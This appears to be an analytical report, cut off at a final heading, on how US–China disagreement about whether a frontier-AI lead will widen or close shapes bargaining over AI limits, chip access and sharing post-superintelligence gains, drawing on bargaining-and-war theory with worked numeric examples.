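# Will an AI lead grow or shrink? How disagreement about the trend affects bargaining between states

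## Today's gap and tomorrow's gap

An AI lead is one state's advantage over another in frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence. When the two states negotiate over limits on AI development, chips, or how to divide any gains from advanced AI, both the current size of the lead and its expected future size matter. A deal signed this year binds both sides for years, so each government compares the terms with the position it would expect to hold in those years without a deal. Two governments can agree about the present lead and still disagree sharply about whether it will grow or shrink.

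In this report, the *leader* is the state ahead in frontier AI and the *follower* is the state behind it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in frontier AI, also treats these roles as generic. In practice, the United States and China mostly fill them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, US developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 months.

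### One estimate, two forecasts

Suppose both governments accept the seven-month figure. Officials in the leading state expect AI systems to take over more and more of AI research, and they think their lead will grow from months to years. Officials in the following state expect to pick up the leader's methods faster than the leader can invent new ones, and to catch up within perhaps three years.

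The follower proposes that both states stop at the same level of capability and split the later gains equally. It considers this fair because it expects to catch up soon anyway. The leader's officials expect to hold almost all of those gains, so they see the proposal as a request to give away half. They offer instead to guarantee the follower a fifth of the gains and access to the leader's models, while the leader stays ahead. They think this is generous because they expect the follower to fall far behind and end up with less without a deal. For the follower, accepting would mean giving up the parity it expects to reach on its own. Both offers fail, even though neither state disputes the current seven-month gap and both bargain in good faith.

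### What there is to bargain over

The most far-reaching proposals would limit development itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Each of the two countries would independently check that the other complied. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a milder limit, a cap on the computing power used to train a model, which the signatories would raise in steps once agreed conditions hold. Finke notes that AI would keep improving under such a cap through better data and algorithms. The lead could therefore still grow or shrink.

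Finke also writes that signatories' incentives may depend sensitively on the gap when they sign, and then assumes that existing trends continue, with the United States around seven months ahead. That assumption is sensible in a paper about how agreements end, but the trend is what the two governments above disagree about. This matters more for longer agreements. Gan examines a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the two countries reach agreement in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Over those eleven years, the lead at signing is a small part of what each side has to estimate.

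States could also agree on how to divide the power and resources that follow superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses a deal in which the United States and China promise, before either has superintelligence, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The reasoning is that a state prefers a guaranteed 20% of later power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Such a deal has to come early, because a state that has won no longer has an incentive to share. It also seems to require that the two states roughly agree on their odds, since a follower that puts its own chance at 50% will probably want much more than 20%.

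States are already bargaining over access to the leader's technology. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and the US Commerce Department has moved to restrict Chinese renting of computing power in overseas data centres. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, an effort he thought was probably many years behind. The value of a licence depends on such estimates, because a buyer who expects good domestic chips in two years will pay less for it than one who expects them in ten.

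The two governments have so far agreed to more modest terms. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and a planned exchange of practices for testing models before release. When President Trump agreed to the channel in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. In November, he and President Xi agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reports that Bessent described this as separate from the competition for AI supremacy. These terms may have come first because none of them requires either side to concede much.

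### Reservation values and the bargaining range

A party's *reservation value* is the least it will accept now, given what it expects to get without a deal. The *bargaining range* is the set of terms that give both parties at least their reservation values. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), an article on why states fight when settling would cost less, illustrates both ideas with two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split and keep their shares, or they can fight a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives each side more than $30 and less than $70 is better for both than war. This range is $40 wide because settling saves the two states $20 each.

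Fearon then changes one assumption, so that each state is sure it would win. Each now expects war to be worth $80, so they would need $160 between them to settle, and there is only $100. No split satisfies both, even though a settlement would save as much in war costs as before.

In the AI case, the alternative to a deal is usually a continued race, and the $20 represents the money each side spends on racing and the danger it faces. The difference in timing is more important. Fearon's two states disagree about who would win a war, but two states in an AI race can agree about who is stronger today and still each have a floor of $80, because they are comparing the deal with an outcome some years away.

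### Capability gap and lag

"The gap" can refer to two quantities, and a forecast that is right for one can be wrong for the other. The *capability gap* is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at one moment, on a stated scale. The *lag* is how long ago the leader's AI was as good as the follower's is now, usually measured in months.

In Epoch AI's figures, the same gap in points can correspond to quite different numbers of months. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. But it also estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. The most likely explanation is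 that the frontier moved faster than its longer trend in early 2026, though averaging over a handful of models could also produce some of the mismatch.

The difference becomes large if progress accelerates. Gan's scenario uses a scale on which 0 is AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months but takes about 15 months to get halfway. A follower that starts six months behind is only 0.058 below the leader on the scale. If it were still six months behind at the end, it would be where the leader was in month 12, short of the halfway mark, and the capability gap would be more than eight times as large. These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates of either country's position. But they mean that if the frontier speeds up, anyone who predicts that the lag will stay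 at seven months is also predicting that the capability gap will widen.

A lag is also a fact about the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes it from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, the estimated lag was roughly four and a half to five and a half months. Reaching the level of Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic launched that April, would take about 11 months from that launch on the overall Chinese trend, or under nine on Moonshot's own trend. scaling01 points out that the forward-looking figure depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much new AI helps research. Two governments can agree on all the historical data and still disagree about these assumptions.

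### What could move the gap

*Recursive self-improvement* happens when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The leader starts with better systems, so it could get the larger boost and pull further ahead.

Other processes help the follower. *Diffusion* is the spread of methods and know-how from the leader to others, whether or not the leader wants it. It happens through published papers, products that competitors can study, and researchers who change jobs. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing such efforts to Chinese labs, but, as scaling01 acknowledges, it is uncertain how much those labs gained. *Espionage* here means the theft of research secrets, code or a model's trained parameters, through hacking or insiders. A follower that stole the parameters would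 have a finished model at once, without working out how the leader made it.

### Two views of technological leads

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the US research organisation RAND, describes two general views of what happens to an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do all the tasks humans can.

On one view, AGI will transform economies and then spread, as earlier technologies did. Rivals invest, imitate and move resources into the new field, and the early advantage wears away, though how long that takes is uncertain. In a companion essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives Britain's monopoly in machinery and American dominance in semiconductors as examples. Britain tried and failed to stop its industrial technology from spreading.

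On the other view, AGI may break the pattern because an AI system, unlike a power loom, can work on its own successor. An early lead could then put a lasting limit on the rival's ability to compete. In the extreme case, the leader would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it impose its terms on everyone else. Sytsma's own model, which also includes deployment and investment, can produce either outcome depending on the assumptions.

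Recent events do not easily settle the matter because they can fit each view. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost and despite US export controls. Many observers took this as a sign that a lead in AI erodes like any other lead. Sytsma's essay raises the alternative possibility that one route to dominance was temporarily blocked while others stayed open.

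Gan's equations allow a more exact statement of the disagreement. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. Write δ for that fraction. Subtracting the follower's progress from the leader's gives:

monthly change in the gap = (leader's research pace − follower's research pace) − δ × gap

The last term grows with the gap, so a bigger lead loses more to diffusion. If the leader's research gains one point a month more than the follower's, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month (roughly the rate in Gan's scenario), the gap settles at ten points, where the two effects cancel. The gap keeps widening only if the leader's research advantage keeps growing, as it might under recursive self-improvement, or if the leader finds ways to reduce the diffusion rate δ. It closes completely only if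 the follower's research becomes at least as fast as the leader's.

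## When different forecasts leave no deal both sides prefer

Two governments with different forecasts can still reach a deal if waiting costs them enough. Suppose they could divide some stock of value today, and call its size 1. If they wait, a fraction d of it survives, and the rest goes on racing, on accidents or on benefits that arrive late. The leader expects a share s_L of what survives, and the follower expects a share s_F. Their reservation values today are therefore d × s_L and d × s_F. There is only 1 to divide, so a deal exists now only if:

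d × (s_L + s_F) ≤ 1

If both sides make the same forecast, their shares add up to 1 and the condition always holds. If their forecasts differ, the shares can add up to more than 1. The excess, s_L + s_F − 1, is the two sides' *optimism about the trend*. Rearranging the condition shows that a deal is still possible as long as this optimism is at most (1 − d)/d. When waiting destroys a tenth of the value, the limit is about 0.11, or 11 percentage points. When waiting destroys no value, the limit is zero.

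*Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Muhamet Yildiz, 2003) gives a simple case. Two people are dividing a dollar that is worth its full value today, a fraction d of it tomorrow, and nothing after that. Each is certain of being the one who makes tomorrow's offer. Since that offer is the last, whoever makes it can take everything, so each wants at least d today. If d is more than half, their demands add up to more than a dollar, and they can't agree today. Both know this from the start, and both know that the delay will waste money.

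Yildiz measures optimism by comparing the two sides' beliefs with each other, not with the truth. A leader could be right about the trend in AI and still find no deal both sides prefer, because the follower is wrong.

### Four pairs of beliefs

Suppose both governments agree that today's balance of power implies a 60:40 split in the leader's favour. If the lead widens, the later split will be 90:10. If it closes, the later split will be 45:55, with the follower slightly ahead. Waiting costs a tenth of the value. If each government is certain of its own forecast, there are four possible pairs of beliefs:

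| Leader's forecast | Follower's forecast | Leader's reservation value | Follower's reservation value | Total | Leader's share in a possible deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead widens | Lead widens | 81 | 9 | 90 | 81 to 91 |
| Lead closes | Lead closes | 40.5 | 49.5 | 90 | 40.5 to 50.5 |
| Lead widens | Lead closes | 81 | 49.5 | 130.5 | No deal |
| Lead closes | Lead widens | 40.5 | 9 | 49.5 | 40.5 to 91 |

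When the two governments agree about the trend, the bargaining range is 10 points wide, the amount that waiting would waste. But a 60:40 split, which reflects today's power, lies outside that range whether they expect the lead to widen or close. If both expect it to widen, the leader will turn down 60 because waiting is worth 81 to it. If both expect it to close, the follower will turn down 40.

In the third row, each government expects the trend to favour it, and their combined demands exceed the total available by 30.5 points. They could reach a deal only if waiting destroyed about 31% of the value instead of 10%.

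In the fourth row, by contrast, the leader fears that its lead will erode and the follower fears that it will grow, so both are keen to settle. The range of deals both prefer is more than 50 points wide and includes the 60:40 split, which might be an obvious compromise. But neither government would want to reveal how worried it is. Yildiz points out that a bargainer's payoff rises with its optimism, so a bargainer whose beliefs the other side cannot observe has a reason to build a reputation for optimism. A government's public confidence about the AI race is therefore weak evidence of what its officials expect.

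Real governments are unlikely to be certain about the trend. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 70% chance that the lead will widen, and the follower thinks there is a 50% chance. The leader expects an average of 76.5 and the follower 32.5. After the cost of waiting, their reservation values are about 69 and 29. These add up to about 98, slightly less than the 100 being divided, so a deal is still possible. If the leader's estimate rises to 80%, the total is about 102 and no deal is acceptable to both. In this example, a deal is possible until the leader's estimate of the chance of a widening lead exceeds the follower's by almost 25 percentage points.

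### Expected power and expected shares

The shares in the condition are what each side expects to get from bargaining, which can be much less than its expected power suggests. Yildiz shows why by extending the dollar game to four days. Suppose the dollar keeps 60% of its value from each day to the next, and each player is always sure of making all the remaining offers. On day three, both hold out for day four, so there is no deal. On day two, both know that refusing means waiting until day four, when the dollar will have shrunk to 36% of its day-two value. Each would therefore accept 36 cents, and whoever makes the offer keeps 64. On day one, the prospect of those 64 cents is worth about 38 cents to each player. A dollar covers both amounts, so they agree immediately.

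Yildiz proves more generally that two sides reach agreement immediately if both will stay optimistic for long enough. An opponent who is still optimistic will concede little even to a stronger side, so neither side gains much by waiting to become stronger. An AI leader that expects to be far ahead in three years should ask whether the follower would concede much more then if it still expected to catch up.

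This result offers limited reassurance about AI. It applies to optimism about shares in a later agreement but, as Yildiz acknowledges, parties may also wait for something they expect to take without an agreement. A leader that expects a decisive strategic advantage has this kind of expectation. The result also requires that neither side expects the other to change its mind soon, since that would give it a reason to wait.

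States that share a forecast may also fail to reach a deal. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) considers states that can use force now to lock in what their present power would win them. A rising state can buy off its rival only by promising generous terms later, and once it is stronger it will want to break the promise. The rival foresees this and may prefer to fight now. For patient states in one version of the model, the rival prefers to fight when the shift in the probability of winning, multiplied by the fraction of value that survives a war, is larger than the fraction the war destroys. If a war destroyed a tenth of the value, a sudden shift of more than about 11 percentage points would be enough. In the example above, the lead could widen by 30 points or close by 15, and either shift would be large enough if it were fast and force were a real option.

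### Adding risk aversion

The calculations so far assume that governments are *risk-neutral*, meaning they value a gamble at its average outcome. A *risk-averse* government would accept less than the average in return for certainty, which makes a deal easier to reach.

Forethought, a research organisation, models this effect in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In the model, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless they agree to share resources. Each controls 10 units of resources now. Without a deal, the winner will end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both states value resources by their logarithm, so they value going from 10 units to 100 as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

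On this scale, winning has a value of 4 and losing 0. A state with a probability p of winning therefore expects a value of 4p, the same as from a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. With even odds, that is 100 units. Each state would prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000. A risk-neutral state with the same odds would hold out for about 5,000.

Forethought defines the surplus as what remains after both sides' reservation values are met. It is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 879 when one side has a 99% chance. Both sides would accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92.5% chance of winning. Beyond that, the stronger side wants more than half, though some deal is acceptable to both at any odds short of certainty. Forethought argues that both states should settle early, because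 the surplus is likely to shrink as it becomes clearer who will win.

All of this assumes that the two states agree on the odds. The following extension gives each state its own odds, and its figures are not Forethought's. If the leader thinks it will win with probability p and the follower thinks it will win with probability r, a deal exists when:

10^(4p) + 10^(4r) ≤ 10,000

Suppose each side is 90% sure that it will win. Their probabilities add up to 180%, so at least one side is badly wrong. A deal is still possible, because each side needs only 3,981 units, for a total of 7,962. If each is 95% sure, each needs 6,310 units, for a total of about 12,620, and no deal is possible. The dividing line for two equally confident states is about 92.5%, where each needs 5,000 units.

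The effect is just as large when confidence is uneven. A leader that is 90% sure of winning needs 3,981 units, and a follower that is 55% sure needs only 158. The same percentages made a deal impossible in the third row of the table, where they were shares that each side was certain to get. If both states were risk-neutral and lost nothing by waiting, almost any excess optimism would block agreement. If their estimated chances of winning added up to 101%, they would be about 100 units short of a deal.

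In Forethought's model, deals remain possible despite this much disagreement because the loser keeps almost nothing and each side has some doubt about its forecast. With so little left for the loser, each side will give up a lot to avoid even a small chance of losing. If the loser instead kept 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, a deal would fail once both sides were more than about 73% sure of winning. Doubt matters because risk aversion makes no difference to a government that is certain of its forecast, so the four rows of the table would look the same with logarithmic values. But for the leader that was 80% sure of a widening lead and the follower that put the chance at 50%, risk aversion lowers the reservation values to about 71 and 21, and a deal becomes possible again.

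### Which assumption fits governments

Fearon thinks that national leaders rarely want to gamble when they could lose a war, because they normally want to keep the territory and power they have. This seems plausible for a deal about everything that follows superintelligence, where losing might mean the end of the state as an independent power. His point applies less to smaller deals. A state's survival does not depend on a chip licence or a two-year limit on training, and a logarithmic curve is almost straight over small gains and losses. Governments negotiating such terms are probably close to risk-neutral, so a modest disagreement about the trend could be enough to prevent a deal if delay does little harm.

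An all-or-nothing contest has a second effect, which works against a deal. In *Bargaining with Optimism*, Yildiz (2010) reviews research on lawsuits, including work by Andreoni and Madoff, who found in theory and in experiments that winner-take-all rules magnify optimism. Suppose two governments are each sure that they will finish with 55% of their combined AI capability. If later shares follow capability, they disagree by 10 points about what each side will get. If whoever is ahead takes everything, each expects the whole prize.

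So a winner-take-all race gives risk-averse governments more to fear but also widens their disagreement, and it is unclear which effect is stronger. Some evidence comes from labour disputes in which an arbitrator must choose one side's final offer. According to Yildiz, parties settle more often under this rule than when the arbitrator can choose any outcome, and Farber and Bazerman argued that optimism alone cannot explain this. Fear of losing outright is one possible explanation, but the parties also write the offers themselves, so the comparison with a court or a race is loose.

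Some officials may care mainly about being first, which the two states cannot share. Powell argues that if two states would otherwise fight over something indivisible, they could instead hold a lottery with the same odds as the fight. Both would be better off, even if they enjoyed risk, because they would avoid the damage of fighting. But this requires them to agree on the odds. No lottery can satisfy both a leader that wants at least a 90% chance of winning and a follower that wants at least 55%.

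If both governments seriously doubted their own forecasts, risk aversion would probably make a large settlement acceptable to both. But it would be unwise to rely on governments having such doubts, because Yildiz cites several studies in which even experienced negotiators showed self-serving biases.

### Should rational governments disagree at all?

Some theorists would object that the third row of the table should not occur between rational governments. Fearon sets out the argument, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Two rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same estimate of its probability. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other doesn't, and each should then treat the other's estimate as evidence. Robert Aumann, another economist, proved the related result that if rational people start from the same beliefs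 and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be the same.

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) illustrates the problem with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Suppose both plan to play with a 4, 5 or 6. Alice can then at best tie with a 4, because Bob won't play with anything lower, so she should play only with a 5 or 6. Bob can reason the same way, so a 5 can also at best tie, which leaves only a 6. Two sixes tie, and both players would lose the fee, so they never play.

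Fey and Ramsay prove the same thing for war under certain assumptions. If both states are willing to fight, each should infer that it has overestimated its own strength or underestimated its opponent's. In the AI case, if the follower refuses a generous offer, the leader should wonder what the follower knows about its own prospects.

The first of two main replies concerns who can stop a war. Fey and Ramsay assume that either state can secure a settlement even if the other would prefer to fight. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), argue that this assumption produces the result, not anything about optimism. In their model, one state makes a single offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. Suppose a strong opponent would accept no less than 60 and a weak one would accept 30. If the state making the offer is confident enough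 that its opponent is weak, it will offer 30, and a strong opponent will refuse and fight. War happens in this model if and only if both sides are optimistic.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay conclude from models in which either side can choose to fight that mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. An AI race is closer to these models than to the dice game, because either state can keep racing whatever the other wants. Their conclusion is compatible with the no-deal condition, because talks can also fail for other reasons, such as Powell's mechanism.

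The second reply is more important for forecasts about AI. Harsanyi's argument assumes a *common prior*, meaning that both sides began with the same probabilities before either learned anything. Alice and Bob share one because both know how dice work. Smith and Stam dropped this assumption in a 2004 model of war, where two states start with different beliefs about who would eventually win. Fey and Ramsay accept that war can result if countries' priors differ for reasons other than information.

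Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, think different priors are a poor way to explain war. They count education, culture and experience as information, and ask what else different priors could represent. In their view, saying that states fight because their priors differ is close to saying that they fight because they like to. They also show that a common prior allows more disagreement than critics suppose. In one of their examples, two states with a common prior both think the first has a one-in-three chance of winning a war. Both then learn the same fact, but because their background information differs, one keeps its estimate and the other raises it to one in two. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, reply that different priors remain a useful way to study how rational opponents settle such disagreements.

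Fey and Ramsay's argument is strong for most military questions, because there have been many wars and analysts who study the same record have some reason to converge. But nobody has yet seen one state's AI take over AI research while another state tried to copy the results, so there is no record of recursive self-improvement to settle how the gap between them would change. Two governments could share all their information and still disagree about whether AI will spread to rivals as earlier technologies did.

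Fearon would call this *bounded rationality*, because he thinks perfectly rational analysts with the same information would reach the same conclusion about a complex problem. He finds it entirely plausible that real analysts don't. The label doesn't affect the bargain. If the leader expects 90 and the follower expects 55, each side's reservation value is the same whether or not a theorist would call them rational.

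Some of the disagreement probably comes from private information, and sharing it could help in principle. Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows why this is difficult. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, and Russia might have compromised if it had known what Japan knew. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and revealing plans or capabilities can weaken a state if war comes. Similarly, an AI leader might have to show how AI is speeding up its research to convince the follower that it is, and that would help the follower catch up.

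## Why both sides may wait for events to prove them right

A government that cannot safely prove its forecast today can hope that events will prove it later. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the follower will see the leader pull away and will have to ask for less. If the follower keeps catching up, the leader will have to lower its demands. Each government expects next year's evidence to support its forecast, so each has a reason to delay a deal until the other has seen that evidence.

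Yildiz proved that two persistently optimistic sides will agree immediately, but the proof assumes that neither expects the other to change its mind soon. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) shows that without this assumption, the sides can delay agreement for a long time.

### Stubborn and persuadable opponents

An example with invented numbers shows how much the assumption matters. Two governments are dividing 100 units, which lose a tenth of their value with each year of delay. Each year, one government has the upper hand and can make the only offer. Both think they have a 70% chance of being that government in any given year.

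If neither side will ever change its mind, each knows that the other will refuse a poor offer and wait for better years. Each therefore insists on about 46 units, which leaves only about 7 more for whichever side has the upper hand. A good chance of winning those 7 units next year is not worth losing a tenth of the total by waiting, so the two sides agree at once.

Now suppose that both expect decisive evidence in a year. If it favours the leader, both will accept that the leader has the upper hand 75% of the time, and they will split the units 75:25. If it favours the follower, they will split them 25:75. Each government is 90% sure that the evidence will favour its own side. Each therefore expects 70 units next year, which is worth 63 today. Together they want 126 units, but there are only 100 to divide, so they wait.

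Both governments still put their own chance of having the upper hand at 70%, and delay does as much harm as before. The only difference is that each now expects the evidence to persuade the other. This expectation requires no extra bias because, as Yildiz points out, anyone who believes they are in a strong position must also believe, to be consistent, that later events will probably show it.

### When the waiting ends

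Evidence usually arrives gradually. In Yildiz's model, each side starts as though it had watched some number of rounds, and it adds every new round to that record. Suppose a round lasts a month and each side starts as though it had seen ten, eight of which went in its favor. Each then gives itself an 80% chance of being favored in the next round, so their combined optimism starts at 60 points (80% plus 80%, less 100%). Both see the same new rounds, so after t months their optimism is 600/(t + 10) points. It falls by more than 5 points in the first month but by only 1 point in the fifteenth.

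The two sides settle when these monthly falls become too small to be worth waiting for. If a fraction d of the value survives each month, they settle when the monthly fall is between 2(1 − d)/d and (1 − d)/d. These are the corrected limits from Yildiz's review, *Bargaining with Optimism*. If 1% of the value is lost each month, the limits are about 2 points and 1 point, and the two sides settle between the seventh and the fourteenth month.

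At that stage the two sides are still 25 to 35 points apart. They settle because they have stopped expecting to change each other's minds. It would take almost 49 years of evidence to lower their optimism to a level that could never cause a delay. Both sides can work out the settlement date at the start, whereas in most models of bargaining with private information, delay is only a possibility, because some types of opponent would settle immediately.

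Stubborn governments may therefore settle sooner than open-minded ones. If each side had started as though it had seen 100 months, 80 of them in its favour, their optimism would still have been 60 points. But the first month's evidence would have reduced it by only 0.6 points, so they would have settled at once. Views about recursive self-improvement are probably closer to the ten-month case, because there is so little history to base them on. A government that expects the next few generations of models to show which side is right has a good reason to wait for them.

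In a review, Yildiz estimates that this kind of learning can make the two sides lose about 17% of what they are dividing. In the example, they would lose between 7% and 13%.

Some evidence for the theory comes from a study the review describes, by Yasutora Watanabe, of medical malpractice lawsuits in Florida between 1985 and 1999. Watanabe fitted a model in which both parties gradually learn how strong the case is. The average time from filing to settlement was 6.6 quarters in the model and 7.4 in reality. Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs began about 96% sure of winning, while defendants gave them a 30% chance, when the real chance was about 50%. Because the estimates of these beliefs come from the model itself, the study is better evidence that learning can explain such delays than that it caused them.

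A lack of news can also be evidence. In a model by John Thanassoulis, which Yildiz also reviews, a seller hopes that a second buyer will appear and push up the price. As time passes without one, both parties become less sure that a second buyer exists. They settle once the seller is no longer hopeful enough, compared with the buyer, to justify more waiting. Similarly, a leader waiting for AI to take over AI research should slowly lose confidence if this doesn't happen. But a seller who is almost certain that a second buyer exists takes so long to lose hope that the first buyer may give in at the start.

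### A point of no return

In these models, the two sides can disagree about who currently has more bargaining power. Governments that agree on today's gap have less scope for that disagreement. Simsek and Yildiz (2014), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, study two sides who both know their current bargaining power and agree on how often a major event will reset it. They disagree only about who will gain when that happens.

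Their optimism is therefore small for the near future and grows the further ahead they look. Suppose such events come once every two years on average, and each side expects to have 75% of the bargaining power after one. Together, they are then too optimistic by 11 percentage points about the balance six months from now, and by 32 points about the balance in two years.

If events of this kind remain equally frequent forever, the two sides agree immediately. They delay when they foresee that bargaining power will soon become more *durable*, meaning that it will change less often. After that date, whoever is ahead will probably stay ahead, and the terms of any deal will reflect this. Until then, the balance can still shift, so each side can hope to be ahead when the date arrives. In a revised version of the paper, Simsek and Yildiz (2016) use *congruence* to mean how closely a side's expected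 payoff follows its current power. Congruence is high once power becomes durable, which makes that date worth waiting for.

An AI lead could become durable in this way if, past some point, the follower could no longer reverse it. Both sides will wait T years for that point if:

e^(−rT) × [1 + K × y × (1 − e^(−λT))] > 1

Here r is the yearly rate at which waiting reduces the value, λ is the number of power-shifting events per year before the lead locks in, and y is the two sides' optimism about the outcome of such an event. K is the congruence after lock-in, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose waiting reduces the value by 10% a year, events come once a year now but once in 50 years after lock-in, and each side again expects to have 75% of the power after an event. Then y is 0.5 and K is about 0.77. The two governments would refuse every deal during roughly the last three years before lock-in,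 and could lose 27% of the value as a result. If lock-in were further away than that, they would lose more by waiting for it than they hoped to gain.

Simsek and Yildiz show that the loss cannot exceed y/(1 + y), which is a third in this example. This limit reaches half only when each side is certain that events will give it everything.

Deadlines have the same effect, because nobody can wait past them for the balance to change again. On 31 July 2011, for example, US party leaders agreed to raise the debt ceiling, three days before the Treasury faced default. Elections can also cause delay. Simsek and Yildiz find that between 1947 and 2012 the US Congress passed about a quarter fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after one. That fits their theory, but politicians may also block a law before an election because passing it would help their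 opponents with voters.

Nobody knows when an AI lead would lock in, or whether it would. Simsek and Yildiz find that an uncertain deadline produces a shorter delay than a firm one, and an uncertain lock-in date would probably do the same. More precise forecasts of the date could therefore prolong the standoff.

In the model, neither side can get anything without a deal, so the two sides still make one when the date arrives. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not need a deal, so two governments that wait until the lead locks in may never make one.

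### Do the gains from a deal only shrink?

Forethought's case for settling early rests on a proof that the expected surplus from a deal can only fall. The proof uses two facts.

Two states that agree on the odds and will see the same news can expect a smaller surplus if they wait, for two reasons. First, they cannot expect the news to move their estimate in a particular direction. If they did, they would have changed the estimate already. Second, the surplus falls faster as the odds become more lopsided than it rises as they become more even. In the race for 10,000 units from the previous section, suppose both states think the leader has an 80% chance of winning, which gives a surplus of about 8,410 units. News next year is equally likely to raise that chance to 95% or lower it to 65%. The surplus would then be about 3,690 or 9,580 units, an average of roughly 6,630, which is almost 1,800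 units less than the surplus available now.

Forethought accepts that the side more likely to win may still want to hold out for better terms. But the weaker side can offer it a larger share, taken from the surplus that waiting would destroy, so both can gain by settling now.

Like the rest of Forethought's model, the proof assumes that both sides agree on the odds. The following example drops that assumption, and its figures are again not Forethought's. Suppose each government is 80% sure that it will win the race. Each would accept 1,585 units to avoid racing, so both prefer many possible deals to a race. But both also expect strong evidence next year that will make them agree that one of them has a 90% chance of winning. Each must think there is an 87.5% chance that this evidence will favour it, or its expectations would be inconsistent with its present estimate of 80%.

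If they settle next year and divide the surplus equally, the favoured side will get about 6,990 units and the other about 3,010. With logarithmic values, each government values this prospect as much as a guaranteed 6,290 units. They would need about 12,580 units between them to settle today, but there are only 10,000. Even if the delay destroyed a tenth of the resources, they would need more than 11,300.

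Both governments would much rather settle today than race, but each refuses today's deal because it expects a better one next year. The weaker side won't solve this by offering more, because neither side thinks it is the weaker one. If both had thought the evidence equally likely to favour either of them, waiting would have been worth only about 4,590 units to each, and an even split today would have satisfied both.

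If both governments are confident enough of winning, the surplus can grow while they wait. When each is 95% sure it will win, no split is acceptable to both today. Evidence that made them both 97% sure of the same winner would create a surplus of about 2,400 units. An outside observer could still reasonably urge them to settle early, since at least one of them must be wrong about the odds, but Forethought's proof doesn't show that the governments themselves would want to.

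### When doubt keeps the peace

In Powell's problem, a declining state may fight because it cannot trust a rising rival's promises. Most models of this problem assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub, 2017) assumes, more realistically, that states estimate future shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. It finds that fear of a shift can still cause war, but less often than the standard models predict. States that keep updating their estimates and allow for error are more likely to stay at peace. Bas and Schub also report support for this in data on power shifts and wars between states.

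Powell's condition for war helps explain why. In the previous section's example, where the threshold was about 11 percentage points, a leader certain of a sudden 15-point loss would prefer to fight. If it instead saw a 60% chance of losing 15 points and a 40% chance of losing nothing, its expected loss would be 9 points, which is below the threshold, so it would prefer not to fight. An AI leader that thinks its lead might grow has another reason to hesitate, because it could start a war to prevent a decline that would never have happened.

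Expectations about the trend still matter. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimates states' future power from data and finds that a state is more likely to be attacked when its expected chance of winning a future war rises. This is compatible with Bas and Schub's result, since doubt can reduce the shift that a rival expects.

Doubt may also just postpone the danger. Bas and Coe model a state that can't see a rival's nuclear programme clearly. Without a deal, it watches and waits, and it attacks when the rival seems about to succeed. Sometimes the rival gets the weapon before the state expects it, and the state may sometimes attack because of a mistaken belief. The same could happen with AI if one state came to believe that the other was close to a decisive advantage. Evidence that settles an argument about the trend could therefore make a deal easier, or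 it could remove the doubt that had kept a frightened state from attacking.

### Applying these models to AI

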